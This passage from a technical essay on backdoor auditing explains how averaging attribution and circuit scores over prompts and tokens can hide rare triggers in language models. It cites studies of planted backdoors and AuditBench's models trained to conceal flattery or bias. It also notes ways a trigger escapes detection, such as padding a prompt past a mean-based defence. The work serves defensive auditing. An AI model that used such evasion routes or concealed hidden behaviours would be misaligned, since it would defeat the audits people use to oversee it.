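s_e(x) ≈ [a_e(x) − a_e(x′)] · ∂m/∂a_e

Here a_e is the signal on connection e, x′ is the altered prompt, and m is the lead of the right answer over the wrong one. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does.

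To check a circuit C, researchers let its connections work normally and give all the others their signals from the altered prompt. They then compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where G is the full model and ∅ is the model with every connection replaced. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the empty circuit scores 0. Scores outside this range are possible.

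Step 2 can hide a trigger before any averaging. Suppose a prompt contains a trigger phrase, and the auditor changes only a name because she doesn't know about the phrase. Both versions then contain the trigger, so the connections that detect it carry nearly the same signal in both, and their scores are close to zero. The choice of m can also hide a trigger. A backdoor that makes the model write gibberish may not change the lead of "Mary" over "John". The calculations below assume that neither problem arises, which makes the auditor's task easier.

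### Dilution and cancellation

Suppose 0.5 per cent of the prompts contain the trigger. A connection that carries the trigger's effect scores 2 on those prompts and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.01. An ordinary connection that scores 0.05 on every prompt ranks above it, although the first connection matters 40 times as much on a triggered prompt. Collecting more prompts of the same kind doesn't help, because the average depends on the share of prompts that contain the trigger. That share would have to reach 2.5 per cent for the two connections to have the same average.

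Scores with opposite signs can also cancel out when averaged. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe the usual order, which is to average the signed scores first and then keep the connections whose averages have the largest absolute values. Suppose a connection adds 0.02 to the right answer's lead on the 99 per cent of prompts that are clean, and subtracts 2 on the 1 per cent that contain a trigger. Its average is 0.99 × 0.02 − 0.01 × 2 = −0.0002, so it drops out of the circuit even though it contributes to both ordinary behaviour and the backdoor. Taking absolute values before averaging would prevent the cancellation and give it about 0.04, but the clean prompts would still dilute the trigger's effect, leaving the connection below the ordinary connection's 0.05.

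Dilution does less harm when the method doesn't keep a fixed number of connections. ACDC, an older method, goes through the connections one by one and cuts each one if doing so changes the model's output by less than a threshold. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues used thresholds between 0.00025 and 0.0016, measured as a KL divergence, a standard distance between two sets of output probabilities. If cutting a connection lowers the probability of the attacker's answer from nearly 1 to 0.135, the divergence is about 2. With 0.5 per cent of prompts triggered, the average is again 0.01, but here that is above all of those thresholds. However, ACDC needs a lot of compute. The full set of runs took about 736 GPU-hours, even though the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

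An auditor would not learn from the faithfulness score that a circuit lacks the backdoor, because faithfulness is also an average over prompts. Suppose the full model scores the right answer 5 points above the attacker's answer on clean prompts, and 5 points below it on the 0.5 per cent of prompts that contain the trigger. The right answer's average lead is 4.95 points. A circuit that reproduces everything except the backdoor gives it a lead of 5 on every prompt. If the empty circuit's lead is zero, the incomplete circuit's faithfulness is 1.01, slightly above the perfect score of 1.

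Even without a backdoor, faithfulness is an imperfect guide. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared equal-sized circuits found by four discovery methods for four tasks. In 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the model's answers less well. They attribute this partly to the replaced signals, which make the remaining components work under conditions that don't occur in the intact model.

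### The mean and the maximum

An obvious remedy for dilution is to rank connections by their largest score on any prompt. This works for rare mechanisms but does badly on common ones. To illustrate, take 1,000 prompts and add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. The standard error of a mean is then 1/√1000, or 0.032. The table compares three connections, with typical values for the maximum:

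| Connection | Mean, in standard errors | Mean of absolute values, in standard errors above noise | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Scores 6 on 1% of prompts | 1.9 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Scores 0.5 on half of the prompts | 7.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The rare connection barely rises above the noise in the mean but is unmistakable in the maximum. The common connection stands out in the mean but not in the maximum, because its largest score of 3.5 is well within the range that noise produces. Taking absolute values before averaging helps the rare connection a little but removes most of the common connection's advantage, because the noise no longer cancels.

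These figures are for one connection at a time. With a million connections, some will look important by chance. For only about one connection with no effect to pass, the threshold must be 4.75 standard errors for the mean and 6.0 for the maximum, which is now the largest of a billion scores. The common connection still passes easily when scores are averaged. The rare one still passes under the maximum, because there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one of its ten prompts scores above 6.0, but to pass under the mean it would have to score 15 on those prompts instead of 6. The two rules are about equally sensitive when the mechanism acts on 4 per cent of the prompts, and the maximum is more sensitive below that share.

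Keeping the top 5 per cent of connections is a much laxer rule. If all the other connections were pure noise, the cut-off would be about 1.96 standard errors in either direction, and the rare connection would pass it slightly less than half the time. When it did pass, it would be one of 50,000 connections in the circuit, and nothing would distinguish it from the rest.

The illustration overstates how well the maximum works because it assumes well-behaved noise. Real scores are heavy-tailed, as Rai and colleagues observed, with a few connections holding most of the total on each prompt. A harmless connection could therefore have a very large score on one odd prompt, and a ranking by maximum would put it near the top. The median is more robust to such outliers, but it ignores anything that happens on fewer than half of the prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025)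 includes a switch from the mean to the median among its tests of how stable circuits are, but that switch would be a mistake for an auditor looking for a rare trigger.

### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues tested what happens when the prompts in a pool rely on different mechanisms. They used four tasks: working out who receives a gift (the example with Mary and John), adding numbers, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. For each pair of tasks, they found one circuit from 600 prompts of the first task, one from 600 prompts of the second, and one from an equal mixture of 600. Every circuit contained 5 per cent of the model's connections. The table gives the faithfulness scores for arithmetic and entity binding in Llama 3.1:

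| Prompts used to find the circuit | EAP-IG, arithmetic | EAP-IG, entity binding | EAP, arithmetic | EAP, entity binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 | 0.92 | −0.13 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.08 |

With EAP-IG, neither task's circuit could do the other task, but the circuit from the mixture did both about as well as the dedicated circuits. Of its connections, 28 per cent were in both dedicated circuits, 15 per cent only in the arithmetic circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither. Averaging had therefore combined two mechanisms into one circuit, and an auditor could not have discovered this from the circuit's scores.

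Other pairs gave similar results, including on GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A mechanism that acts on half of the prompts usually shows up after averaging, as expected, because halving a large score still leaves it well above most of the others.

The cruder method, EAP, gave the same pattern in seven of nine pairs. In the pair shown in the table, the mixed circuit kept most of the arithmetic and lost nearly all of the entity binding, even though 46 per cent of its connections were exclusive to the entity-binding circuit and only 24 per cent were exclusive to the arithmetic circuit. These shares don't support the explanation that arithmetic connections crowded out the others, but a few essential connections may have been missing. An auditor who finds many of a mechanism's connections in a circuit therefore can't be sure that the mechanism still works there.

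### How small a share survives

Rai and colleagues also varied the mixture in steps of 10 percentage points. On GPT-2, they mixed the gift task with sequence completion and compared each mixed circuit with a dedicated circuit found on the gift task alone. When the gift task made up 30 per cent of the prompts, the mixed circuit reached 88 per cent of the dedicated circuit's faithfulness on that task, and at 40 per cent it matched the dedicated circuit. On Llama, the mixed circuits found with EAP-IG came close to the dedicated ones at every mixture.

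So a share of 10 per cent can be enough in a large model, at least when the circuit may keep 5 per cent of a million connections. But 10 per cent, or 60 prompts out of 600, was the smallest share in the sweep, and an attacker who keeps a trigger secret has no reason to let it appear nearly that often. Rai and colleagues expect that averaging may only partly recover a mechanism that few prompts use, but they did not measure this. No published test appears to have measured how averaging affects a mechanism that acts on fewer than 10 per cent of the prompts. Extending the same sweep to shares of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent would be straightforward, and a planted backdoor could serve as the second task.

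### Several circuits for one task

Researchers would normally avoid mixing unrelated tasks, but prompts that seem to belong to the same task may also rely on different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, for instance by changing the number of people in a sentence or replacing names with letters. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as failed if the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than random variation in the test prompts would explain.

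Of 136 pairs of variants across the three models, only 43 transferred in both directions, while 86 transferred in one direction and 7 in neither. Some of the failures were large. One test on Qwen2.5 used prompts that list eight objects and ask about the last one. On these prompts, the circuit found using them had a faithfulness of 0.93, while the circuit found using prompts about the first object had only 0.27.

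Rai and colleagues treat only the seven two-way failures as strong evidence of different mechanisms. A one-way transfer may just mean that one mechanism includes the other. For example, adding three numbers may use everything that adding two does.

Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 Small had to make a verb agree with its subject. The prompts came from several sentence templates, which fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Since nobody can list every possible template, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task. Their argument applies especially to backdoors, because a trigger is in effect a template that the auditor hasn't thought of.

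*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit from a single run on a single prompt instead of averaging over many. The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards through the signals that make each attention head attend to a particular token. On the gift task, the circuits from GPT-2 formed two clear clusters, depending on whether the receiver's name came before or after the giver's. In Pythia, a model of similar size, the clusters depended on the wording of the sentence instead.

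One head that copies the receiver's name to the output works in both of GPT-2's clusters, but its incoming signals point in roughly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative). The signals mark the name as the second item in a pair when the receiver comes second, while the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure when the receiver comes first. Averaging the signals over both kinds of prompt would cancel much of what the signals within each kind share. The EAP scores need not cancel, because each signal helps the model give the right answer, so it may have a positive score.

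Franco and colleagues represent each cluster by the real circuit that is closest on average to the others, so averaging doesn't blur it. But this choice also favours the typical prompt, and a rare trigger inside a large cluster would not appear in the representative. Their selection of prompts would be a bigger problem for an auditor. They traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, which is sensible for studying how a task works but would exclude every prompt on which a backdoor made the model answer wrongly.

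### Different circuits, same mechanism

Looking at prompts or groups of prompts separately brings the opposite risk, that the auditor mistakes a harmless difference between circuits for a hidden mechanism. Makou and colleagues tested how often circuits differ even though they compute the same thing. In their task, the model is given a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to copy the next word. They changed only how common the words were in the model's training data. Using ACDC, they found 75 circuits in five Pythia models, with three runs per model on each of four word-frequency bands and a control set.

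Most of the circuits' apparent specialisation was noise from the search. They looked specialised because two circuits for the same band shared slightly more connections than two circuits for different bands, a difference that was statistically reliable in every model. Makou and colleagues then added the connections found in only one band's circuit to those that all bands shared. Connections specialised for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words, but the added connections helped the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as their own. Only 1 or 2 per cent of these connections turned up in all three runs.

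A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. Makou and colleagues checked whether their circuit tests could do so by training small models in which a cue selects one of two rules: copy a word from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of the models, removing components directly confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the circuit tests detected the difference.

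This control resembles a backdoor because a cue in the prompt switches the model to another mechanism. It is encouraging for an auditor who can already sort her prompts by the cue, but if she can't, the test can miss a rare trigger. The smallest difference in accuracy that the comparison between bands could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. A backdoor that acts on 0.5 per cent of the prompts can change the accuracy over the whole pool by at most 0.5 points, which is too little to detect reliably.

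These results also weaken the evidence from Wu and colleagues, which rests largely on how few connections the circuits share. The seven pairs that failed in both directions still shared between 30 and 48 per cent of their connections, compared with 58 per cent for circuits from two halves of the same variant and 3 per cent for random ones, so overlap alone would be a poor way to identify those pairs. Transfer tests, such as those of Rai and colleagues, are better evidence because they check what a circuit can do.

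### Counting prompts instead of averaging scores

Another way to combine prompts is to find a circuit for each one and count how often each component appears, so that a single huge score has no more influence than a moderate one. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks and five language models, with 1,000 prompts per task. Each prompt's circuit contained the top 10 per cent of components, and the task's circuit contained the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

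A threshold of one half always excludes a rare mechanism, however strong its effect. Lowering the threshold far enough to include the mechanism would also let in components that appear by chance. If each prompt's circuit were filled at random, every component would appear in about 10 per cent of the circuits, so a threshold of 0.5 per cent would include them all. The per-prompt circuits would have to be much smaller for such a low count to be informative.

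*LLM Forensics* uses a similar count to find the features behind its French-language backdoor, and accepts a feature if it ranks in the top 20 on at least 25 of 50 prompts. This rule is reasonable there because the experimenters knew the trigger and put it in every prompt, so the rule keeps the backdoor's features and removes those that rank highly by chance on a few prompts. The same rule would remove the backdoor's features if it were applied to a month of ordinary prompts, few of which would contain the trigger.

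Li and Subramani also found that the overlap between a task's circuit and each prompt's circuit depends heavily on the size of the parts counted. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of each prompt's circuit when the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9 per cent when they were single neurons. The larger parts were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. Switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit, compared with 29.4 points more for neurons.

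An auditor can look for a backdoor in circuits made of whole MLP blocks or of single neurons, and both have drawbacks. A backdoor in a language model probably runs through the same blocks as everything else, so a circuit of whole blocks may not single it out even without averaging. Single neurons are more promising, and the early experiments on traffic signs did find neurons that responded only to the trigger. But these models have between 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, and most of those in any one prompt's circuit do not recur across prompts, whether or not there is a backdoor, so a neuron that matters on only a few prompts is not suspicious in itself.

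As with attribution maps, comparing a suspect model's circuit with a clean model's requires the same attribution method for both. When Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and another method to the same task and model, the two circuits shared only 23 per cent of their components, whereas two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56 per cent.

### Sorting the prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose to keep the average but to sort the prompts first, so that each average covers prompts that use similar connections. Their method works as follows:

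1. Score every connection on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that together hold 99 per cent of the total absolute score.
3. Compress these marks to 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Group the prompts with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

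When the tasks were unrelated, every cluster on all three models contained prompts from only one task, although the algorithm had no task labels. When Rai and colleagues instead divided the prompts at random, both the groups and their circuits mixed the tasks.

Within a single task, the results were mixed. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, the clustering put most prompts of the two variants into different clusters. But the clusters' circuits showed a clear division of labour in only four of these pairs and a weaker one in a fifth pair. Random groups showed a division of labour in two of the seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the clustering was not consistently better than random. Rai and colleagues had to supply the number of clusters for these tests, because the automatic rule typically chose about ten when there were only two or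 three variants.

One of their tests used groups slightly smaller than the 10 per cent in the mixing experiment. The pool for Llama contained equal numbers of prompts from 13 variants of four tasks, so each variant made up about 7.7 per cent. Several variants, including all three kinds of arithmetic prompt, got their own clusters. This is good evidence that sorting can separate fairly small groups, but a pool of 13 equal groups is quite different from one large group with a few exceptions.

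The way k-means works suggests that such exceptions are much harder to separate. The algorithm is designed to minimise the total squared distance between prompts and the centres of their clusters. Suppose 5 of 1,000 prompts contain a trigger and lie together at a distance D from the rest. Giving them their own cluster reduces the total by about 5D². Splitting the other 995 prompts in half along a direction in which they vary with standard deviation s reduces it by about 0.64 × 995 × s², if they follow a bell curve. With only two clusters, isolating the triggered prompts therefore gives the lower total only if D is more than about 11 times s. If 50 of the 1,000 prompts contained the trigger, about 3.5 times s would be enough.

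Using more clusters makes the triggered prompts more likely to separate from the rest, so the automatic rule's tendency to split too much may be an advantage here. With a needless split, the auditor spends some time examining an extra group of harmless prompts. If she allows too few clusters, the triggered prompts stay in a large group, and averaging over that group dilutes them as before.

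## Averaging over the tokens of a prompt or an answer

An auditor who examines one prompt at a time can still miss a trigger because of averaging. A language model represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient has a separate derivative for each number. Software combines these derivatives into one score per token before anyone looks at them. Because an answer can be hundreds of tokens long, the quantity that the attribution explains is often also an average over its tokens.

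### One score per token

For a token with embedding x and derivatives g, each with d entries, there are four common scores:

- the signed mean, (1/d) · Σ g_j
- the L1 norm, Σ |g_j|
- the L2 norm, √(Σ g_j²)
- gradient times embedding, Σ g_j · x_j

Suppose embeddings have four dimensions, and a trigger word has derivatives (3, −3, 2, −2) while a harmless word has (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The signed mean is 0 for the trigger word and 0.5 for the harmless word, so it ranks the harmless word higher. The L1 norms are 10 and 2, and the L2 norms are 5.1 and 1, so both norms rank the trigger word higher.

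A deeper problem with the signed mean is that the sign of an embedding dimension is arbitrary. An engineer could flip the signs of the second and fourth dimensions of every embedding and add a step that flips them back before the model uses them. The model would give the same answers, but the signed mean would be 2.5 for the trigger and 0 for the harmless word. Neither norm would change. Gradient times embedding wouldn't change either, because g_j and x_j switch signs together. Its terms can still cancel, though. With the original derivatives, the trigger scores 10 if its embedding is (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 if it is (1, 1, 1, 1).

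### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, measured how much these choices matter. They planted shortcuts in two kinds of text classifier, BERT (an early transformer) and an LSTM (an older design that processes a text word by word). To do this, they inserted invented tokens into some training texts and let these tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, the label depended on which of two tokens came first, so neither token alone indicated the label.

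The classifiers did learn the shortcuts. They labelled at least 99.7 per cent of test texts correctly when only the planted tokens gave the label away, whereas classifiers trained on the original texts were right half the time. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews:

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
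|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, signed mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The methods in the first two rows use the same derivatives and differ only in how they combine them. On BERT, one found nearly all of the planted tokens and the other found fewer than half. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the signed mean also explains why other researchers found a single planted token only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

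The signed mean's score of about 0.4 on BERT is roughly what you would expect if the planted token had by far the largest mean in absolute terms but a random sign, since it would then rank first about half the time and last otherwise. BERT's standard design could produce this. It subtracts the average across dimensions from each embedding before the first layer, so adding the same amount to every dimension has no effect, and a token's derivatives must sum to zero. If the experiment took the gradient before that step, the signed mean was only rounding error.

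No method was best for both the LSTM and BERT. On the LSTM, the L2 norm typically found only one token of an ordered pair, while gradient times embedding found 92 per cent of the tokens. But gradient times embedding did worst on BERT. Both designs are now mostly of historical interest, so the ranking may not carry over to current language models. The cancellation can occur with any embedding.

### One decisive token among a hundred

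Some defences combine the token scores into a single score for the text. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), for example, describes a defence that scores each token by its gradient and the attention it receives, then combines these scores into an anomaly score for the sentence. The defence flags sentences with high scores and neutralises their most suspicious tokens.

Such a defence can miss a trigger if it takes the mean of the token scores rather than the maximum. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, of which the trigger scores 5 and the other 99 score 0.1 each. The mean is 0.149, slightly less than for a harmless prompt in which every token scores 0.15. The maximum is 5 for the first prompt and 0.15 for the second. If the first prompt had only 20 tokens, with the others still scoring 0.1, its mean would be 0.345, so an attacker could hide the trigger from a defence that uses the mean by padding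 the prompt.

The same dilution occurs in the answer. For an answer with T tokens, the usual quantity to explain is the average loss,

L = −(1/T) · Σ_t log p(y_t)

where p(y_t) is the probability that the model gives to the t-th token of the answer, given everything before it. The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients for the individual tokens.

Suppose the model answers a multiple-choice question with 99 tokens of explanation and then one letter. A trigger word in the prompt has a score of 5 for the letter and 0 for each explanation token, so its average is 0.05. An ordinary word with a score of 0.1 for every token of the answer has an average of 0.1. The ordinary word ranks above the trigger, even though the trigger's score for the letter is 50 times as high, because averaging gives each explanation token the same weight as the letter. Adding up the scores instead would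 give 5 for the trigger and 10 for the ordinary word, which leaves the order unchanged.

Using a loss also weakens the signal in a way that has nothing to do with averaging. With two possible letters, let m be the margin, the score of the chosen letter minus the score of the other. Then

∇ log p = (1 − p) · ∇m

If a backdoor makes the model give the attacker's letter a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the loss is only a hundredth as large as the gradient of the margin. This is another case of saturation, and explaining the margin instead of the loss avoids it.

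### Tracing a backdoor to its training data

An auditor who has caught a triggered answer may also want to know which training examples caused it. Training-data attribution gives each example a score for its contribution to a particular output. One simple method, gradient similarity, asks what one more training step on an example z would do. The step changes the model's weights by −η∇ℓ(z), where ℓ is the training loss and η the step size. If B(q) measures the model's behaviour on the prompt q, it changes by approximately

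−η · ∇B(q) · ∇ℓ(z)

The auditor has to choose B, which may be the loss over the whole answer or the score of a single token. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested how much this choice matters for finding a backdoor.

They fine-tuned three language models on 5,000 school science questions, each with an explanation and an answer. In 500 of these, a trigger phrase appeared in a context that activated the backdoor, and the answer was wrong. Another 500 contained the phrase in a harmless context and had the right answer. The poisoned examples kept the original explanation, so almost all of the training text was normal and only the final letter was poisoned. In one poisoned example, which asks whether a mug or a gorilla is a living thing, the explanation correctly rules out the mug, but the answer given is the mug.

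The auditor's task was to rank the training examples so that the 500 poisoned ones came first. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5, and the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores about 0.1. TracIn is a version of gradient similarity that adds up the products over several training checkpoints.

| Model and method | Loss over whole answer | Score of attacker's letter | Margin over other letters |
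|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, gradient similarity | 0.441 / 0.092 | 0.521 / 0.221 | 0.523 / 0.180 |
| Qwen3-8B, TracIn | 0.879 / 0.481 | 0.966 / 0.872 | 0.933 / 0.782 |
| Gemma-2-9B, gradient similarity | 0.447 / 0.095 | 0.549 / 0.260 | 0.728 / 0.296 |
| Gemma-2-9B, TracIn | 0.786 / 0.246 | 0.946 / 0.855 | 0.933 / 0.826 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient similarity | 0.488 / 0.121 | 0.518 / 0.448 | 0.545 / 0.387 |
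| Llama-3.1-8B, TracIn | 0.543 / 0.115 | 0.583 / 0.464 | 0.581 / 0.363 |

Targeting the letter worked better than targeting the loss over the whole answer in every row. Two other methods, TRAK and LESS, showed the same pattern on precision and recall. Whether the letter's own score or its margin works better depends on the model and the method.

The two measures can give very different impressions. For gradient similarity on Llama, switching from the loss to the letter's score raised the ROC area only from 0.488 to 0.518, but it raised the share of poisoned examples among the 250 top-ranked ones from 16 to 76 per cent. The remaining poisoned examples must have ranked very low, which is bad for somebody cleaning the data but much less so for an auditor who reads only the top of the list.

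Li and colleagues also removed the 500 top-ranked examples and retrained Qwen. With TracIn and the letter's score, the attack's success rate fell from 81 to 5 per cent, the same as after removing all the poison. With the loss over the whole answer, it fell only to 56 per cent on average and varied widely between training runs.

These rankings depended on a prompt that contained the trigger. With a clean prompt and the attacker's letter as the target, TracIn's area under the precision-recall curve on Qwen was 0.308 instead of 0.872. That is still about three times chance, but an auditor without a triggered input would also have to guess which answer the attacker wants.

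### When the average is the better target

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave some training examples a wrong answer and others an explanation taken from a different question. Whether it was better to target the final letter or the whole explanation depended on which kind of error they were looking for. For the wrong answers on Qwen, targeting the letter gave areas under the precision-recall curve between 0.64 and 0.94, while the loss over the explanation gave only 0.11 to 0.13. For the mismatched explanations, gradient similarity scored higher with the loss over the explanation (0.596) than with the letter's margin (0.242).

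A mismatched explanation affects many tokens, so averaging over them should strengthen the evidence. An auditor who always targets the final answer could miss a backdoor that corrupts the reasoning but leaves the answer unchanged.

However, the experiments don't isolate the effect of averaging. Moving from the loss over the whole answer to the letter's score changes both the number of tokens and whether a loss is used. Li and colleagues did not test the loss on the letter alone, which would have separated the two effects. They describe the weak results for wrong answers as consistent with dilution, which is a fair reading, but saturation may account for part of the difference.

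### A failure without any tokens

The CIFAR-10 backdoor test in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* suggests that saturation matters. Each triggered prediction was caused by 50 poisoned training images. Gradient similarity computed on the final network ranked only 1.0 per cent of them in its top 50, no better than random selection at 1.1 per cent. Token dilution can't explain this failure, because an image classifier's answer has no tokens to average over.

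Comparing the network's internal activity on the two pictures found 98.5 per cent of the poisoned examples. The paper's own method, which measures how much more uncertain the prediction becomes when a set of examples is missing, found all of them. Unlike these two methods, gradient similarity depends on how well the network already fits an example, through the training loss. By the end of training, a network that has learned the backdoor will have little loss on the poisoned pictures, so their gradients will be tiny, however important those pictures were earlier.

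This would also explain why TracIn did much better than gradient similarity on Qwen and Gemma. TracIn adds up gradients from earlier checkpoints, including some from before the model had learned the backdoor. The sum therefore recovers evidence that the finished model no longer contains, much as integrated gradients recovers a saturated trigger by starting from a baseline without the trigger.

An earlier method from the same group as the science-question experiments ranks examples without averaging over the answer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares examples using the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and the gradient with respect to the internal state at the first token of the answer. On three language models with planted backdoors, the method's area under the precision-recall curve was about 1.0, compared with at most 0.113 for six methods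 based on the gradients of the model's weights. But the methods differ in much more than averaging, so this is weak evidence about the effect of averaging. The first token of the answer would also contain little information about a backdoor that changes only the last token of the answer, though the internal state at the end of the prompt might still reflect the trigger.

The same method can score the individual tokens of a suspicious training example, and at that stage it does combine the tokens of the model's answer, by rescaling the gradient at each answer token to length 1 and adding up the results. One decisive token among 100 therefore gets the same weight as each of the others, even if its gradient was 50 times larger before rescaling.

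All of these methods can also underestimate the effect of examples that work only in combination. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to create a backdoor when a model is fine-tuned on them alone, but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. In a toy model, the clean examples removed an ambiguity by showing that only the trigger goes with the bad behaviour. Scoring each example in isolation would miss this effect, so an auditor might dismiss the poison as too weak to matter.

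### Single positions and rare features

Recent audits of language models mostly examine the model's internals. *LLM Forensics* studies models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It avoids averaging over tokens by computing attributions only at the last token of the prompt, where the trigger ends. An earlier paper, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), explains why this position is a good choice. It shows how attention heads in the first 10 to 20 per cent of the layers gather information from the nine tokens of a French trigger into the last one. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know which position to choose.

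Even at the right position, a component with a high score may not look like a backdoor. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads that matter most for the trigger and the ten that matter most for the language of ordinary text. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model. In *LLM Forensics*, strengthening any one of the three high-scoring late-layer features made the model write French at most 3 per cent of the time, and removing all three left the triggered switch to French intact.

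The sparse autoencoders in that study also involve averaging. They learn to reconstruct a model's internal activity with a small average error over billions of tokens, so a rare trigger has little influence on which features they learn. Triggered examples made up about 0.02 per cent of the autoencoders' ordinary training data. Raising this to about 1 per cent improved the F1 score of the best detector of the French trigger in one late layer from 0.30 to 0.87. Rarity doesn't always hide the trigger, since the best detector in an earlier layer already scored 0.95 at 0.02 per cent.

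*LLM Forensics* also reports what happened when the autoencoders never saw the trigger, as in an audit where nobody knows it. Some of their features could still make the model write French or German on ordinary prompts more than 90 per cent of the time. But replacing the model's activity with these autoencoders' reconstruction reduced the rate of triggered switching to 16 per cent for French and zero for German. The reconstruction had lost most of the trigger's effect before anyone removed a feature, so an auditor who studied only the reconstruction would have seen a much weaker backdoor.

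### Audits for hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each tool and ended each investigation with ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool, which used another model to write openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. A tool based on sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

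That tool lists the 50 strongest features at each token of 50 general prompts, rather than averaging over tokens. To reduce noise, a language model then discards the positions whose features don't share a theme. This filter might discard a trigger, because one revealing feature among 49 unrelated ones would look like noise, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not test that. The tool's one clear success was on a version biased against AI regulation. Features related to AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and it identified the bias in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. Several other tools did better, with 14 or 15.

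Neither *LLM Forensics* nor *AuditBench* compares averaged with unaveraged scores in its main results. Both show that auditors can work with individual token positions, but not how much the auditors would have lost by averaging.

For triggered behaviour, the choice of prompts may matter more than the averaging. One hidden behaviour in *AuditBench* resembles a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everybody else normally. None of the tools that read or alter the model's internal activity helped the agent find this behaviour. A tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation did help, and it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

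## Choosing what to average and checking what was lost

An auditor has to choose what to average before she knows what she is looking for, so she needs a way to check what each average removed. Suppose an insurer has bought a model that classifies photographs of damaged cars as "pay" or "refer", where "refer" sends the claim to a human assessor. The insurer suspects that a few repair shops know how to make the model output "pay". The insurer doesn't know what the trick is, but it has plenty of photographs from past claims.

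### Which inputs, and how many

Here the auditor has a pool of photographs, a few of which may contain a trigger. If she already knew that a particular photograph contained the trigger, she would only have to locate it and could go straight to the noise-scale sweep below. With only clean photographs, she would do better to search for a trigger, as SmoothInv does, than to compare ways of averaging their maps.

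She also has to decide whether she is looking for a common cause or a rare one. Here the cause is rare because only a few repair shops know the trick, so averaging over many photographs would dilute it.

The pool must also be large enough that it is likely to contain the trigger. If a share p of the inputs contain it, the chance that n independent inputs include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this formula to work out sample sizes for safety tests. To keep the chance of missing a failure below 5 per cent, a tester needs 299 prompts if one in 100 causes the failure, 2,995 if one in 1,000 does, and 29,956 if one in 10,000 does. If one photograph in 1,000 contains the trigger, an auditor with 200 photographs has an 82 per cent chance of having none that contain it. At the same 5 per cent threshold, even a perfect method that found nothing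 in those 200 would rule out only triggers present in more than about 1.5 per cent of photographs.

These figures hold only if the method detects every triggered input. If it detects only 60 per cent of them, she needs about 5,000 photographs instead of 3,000.

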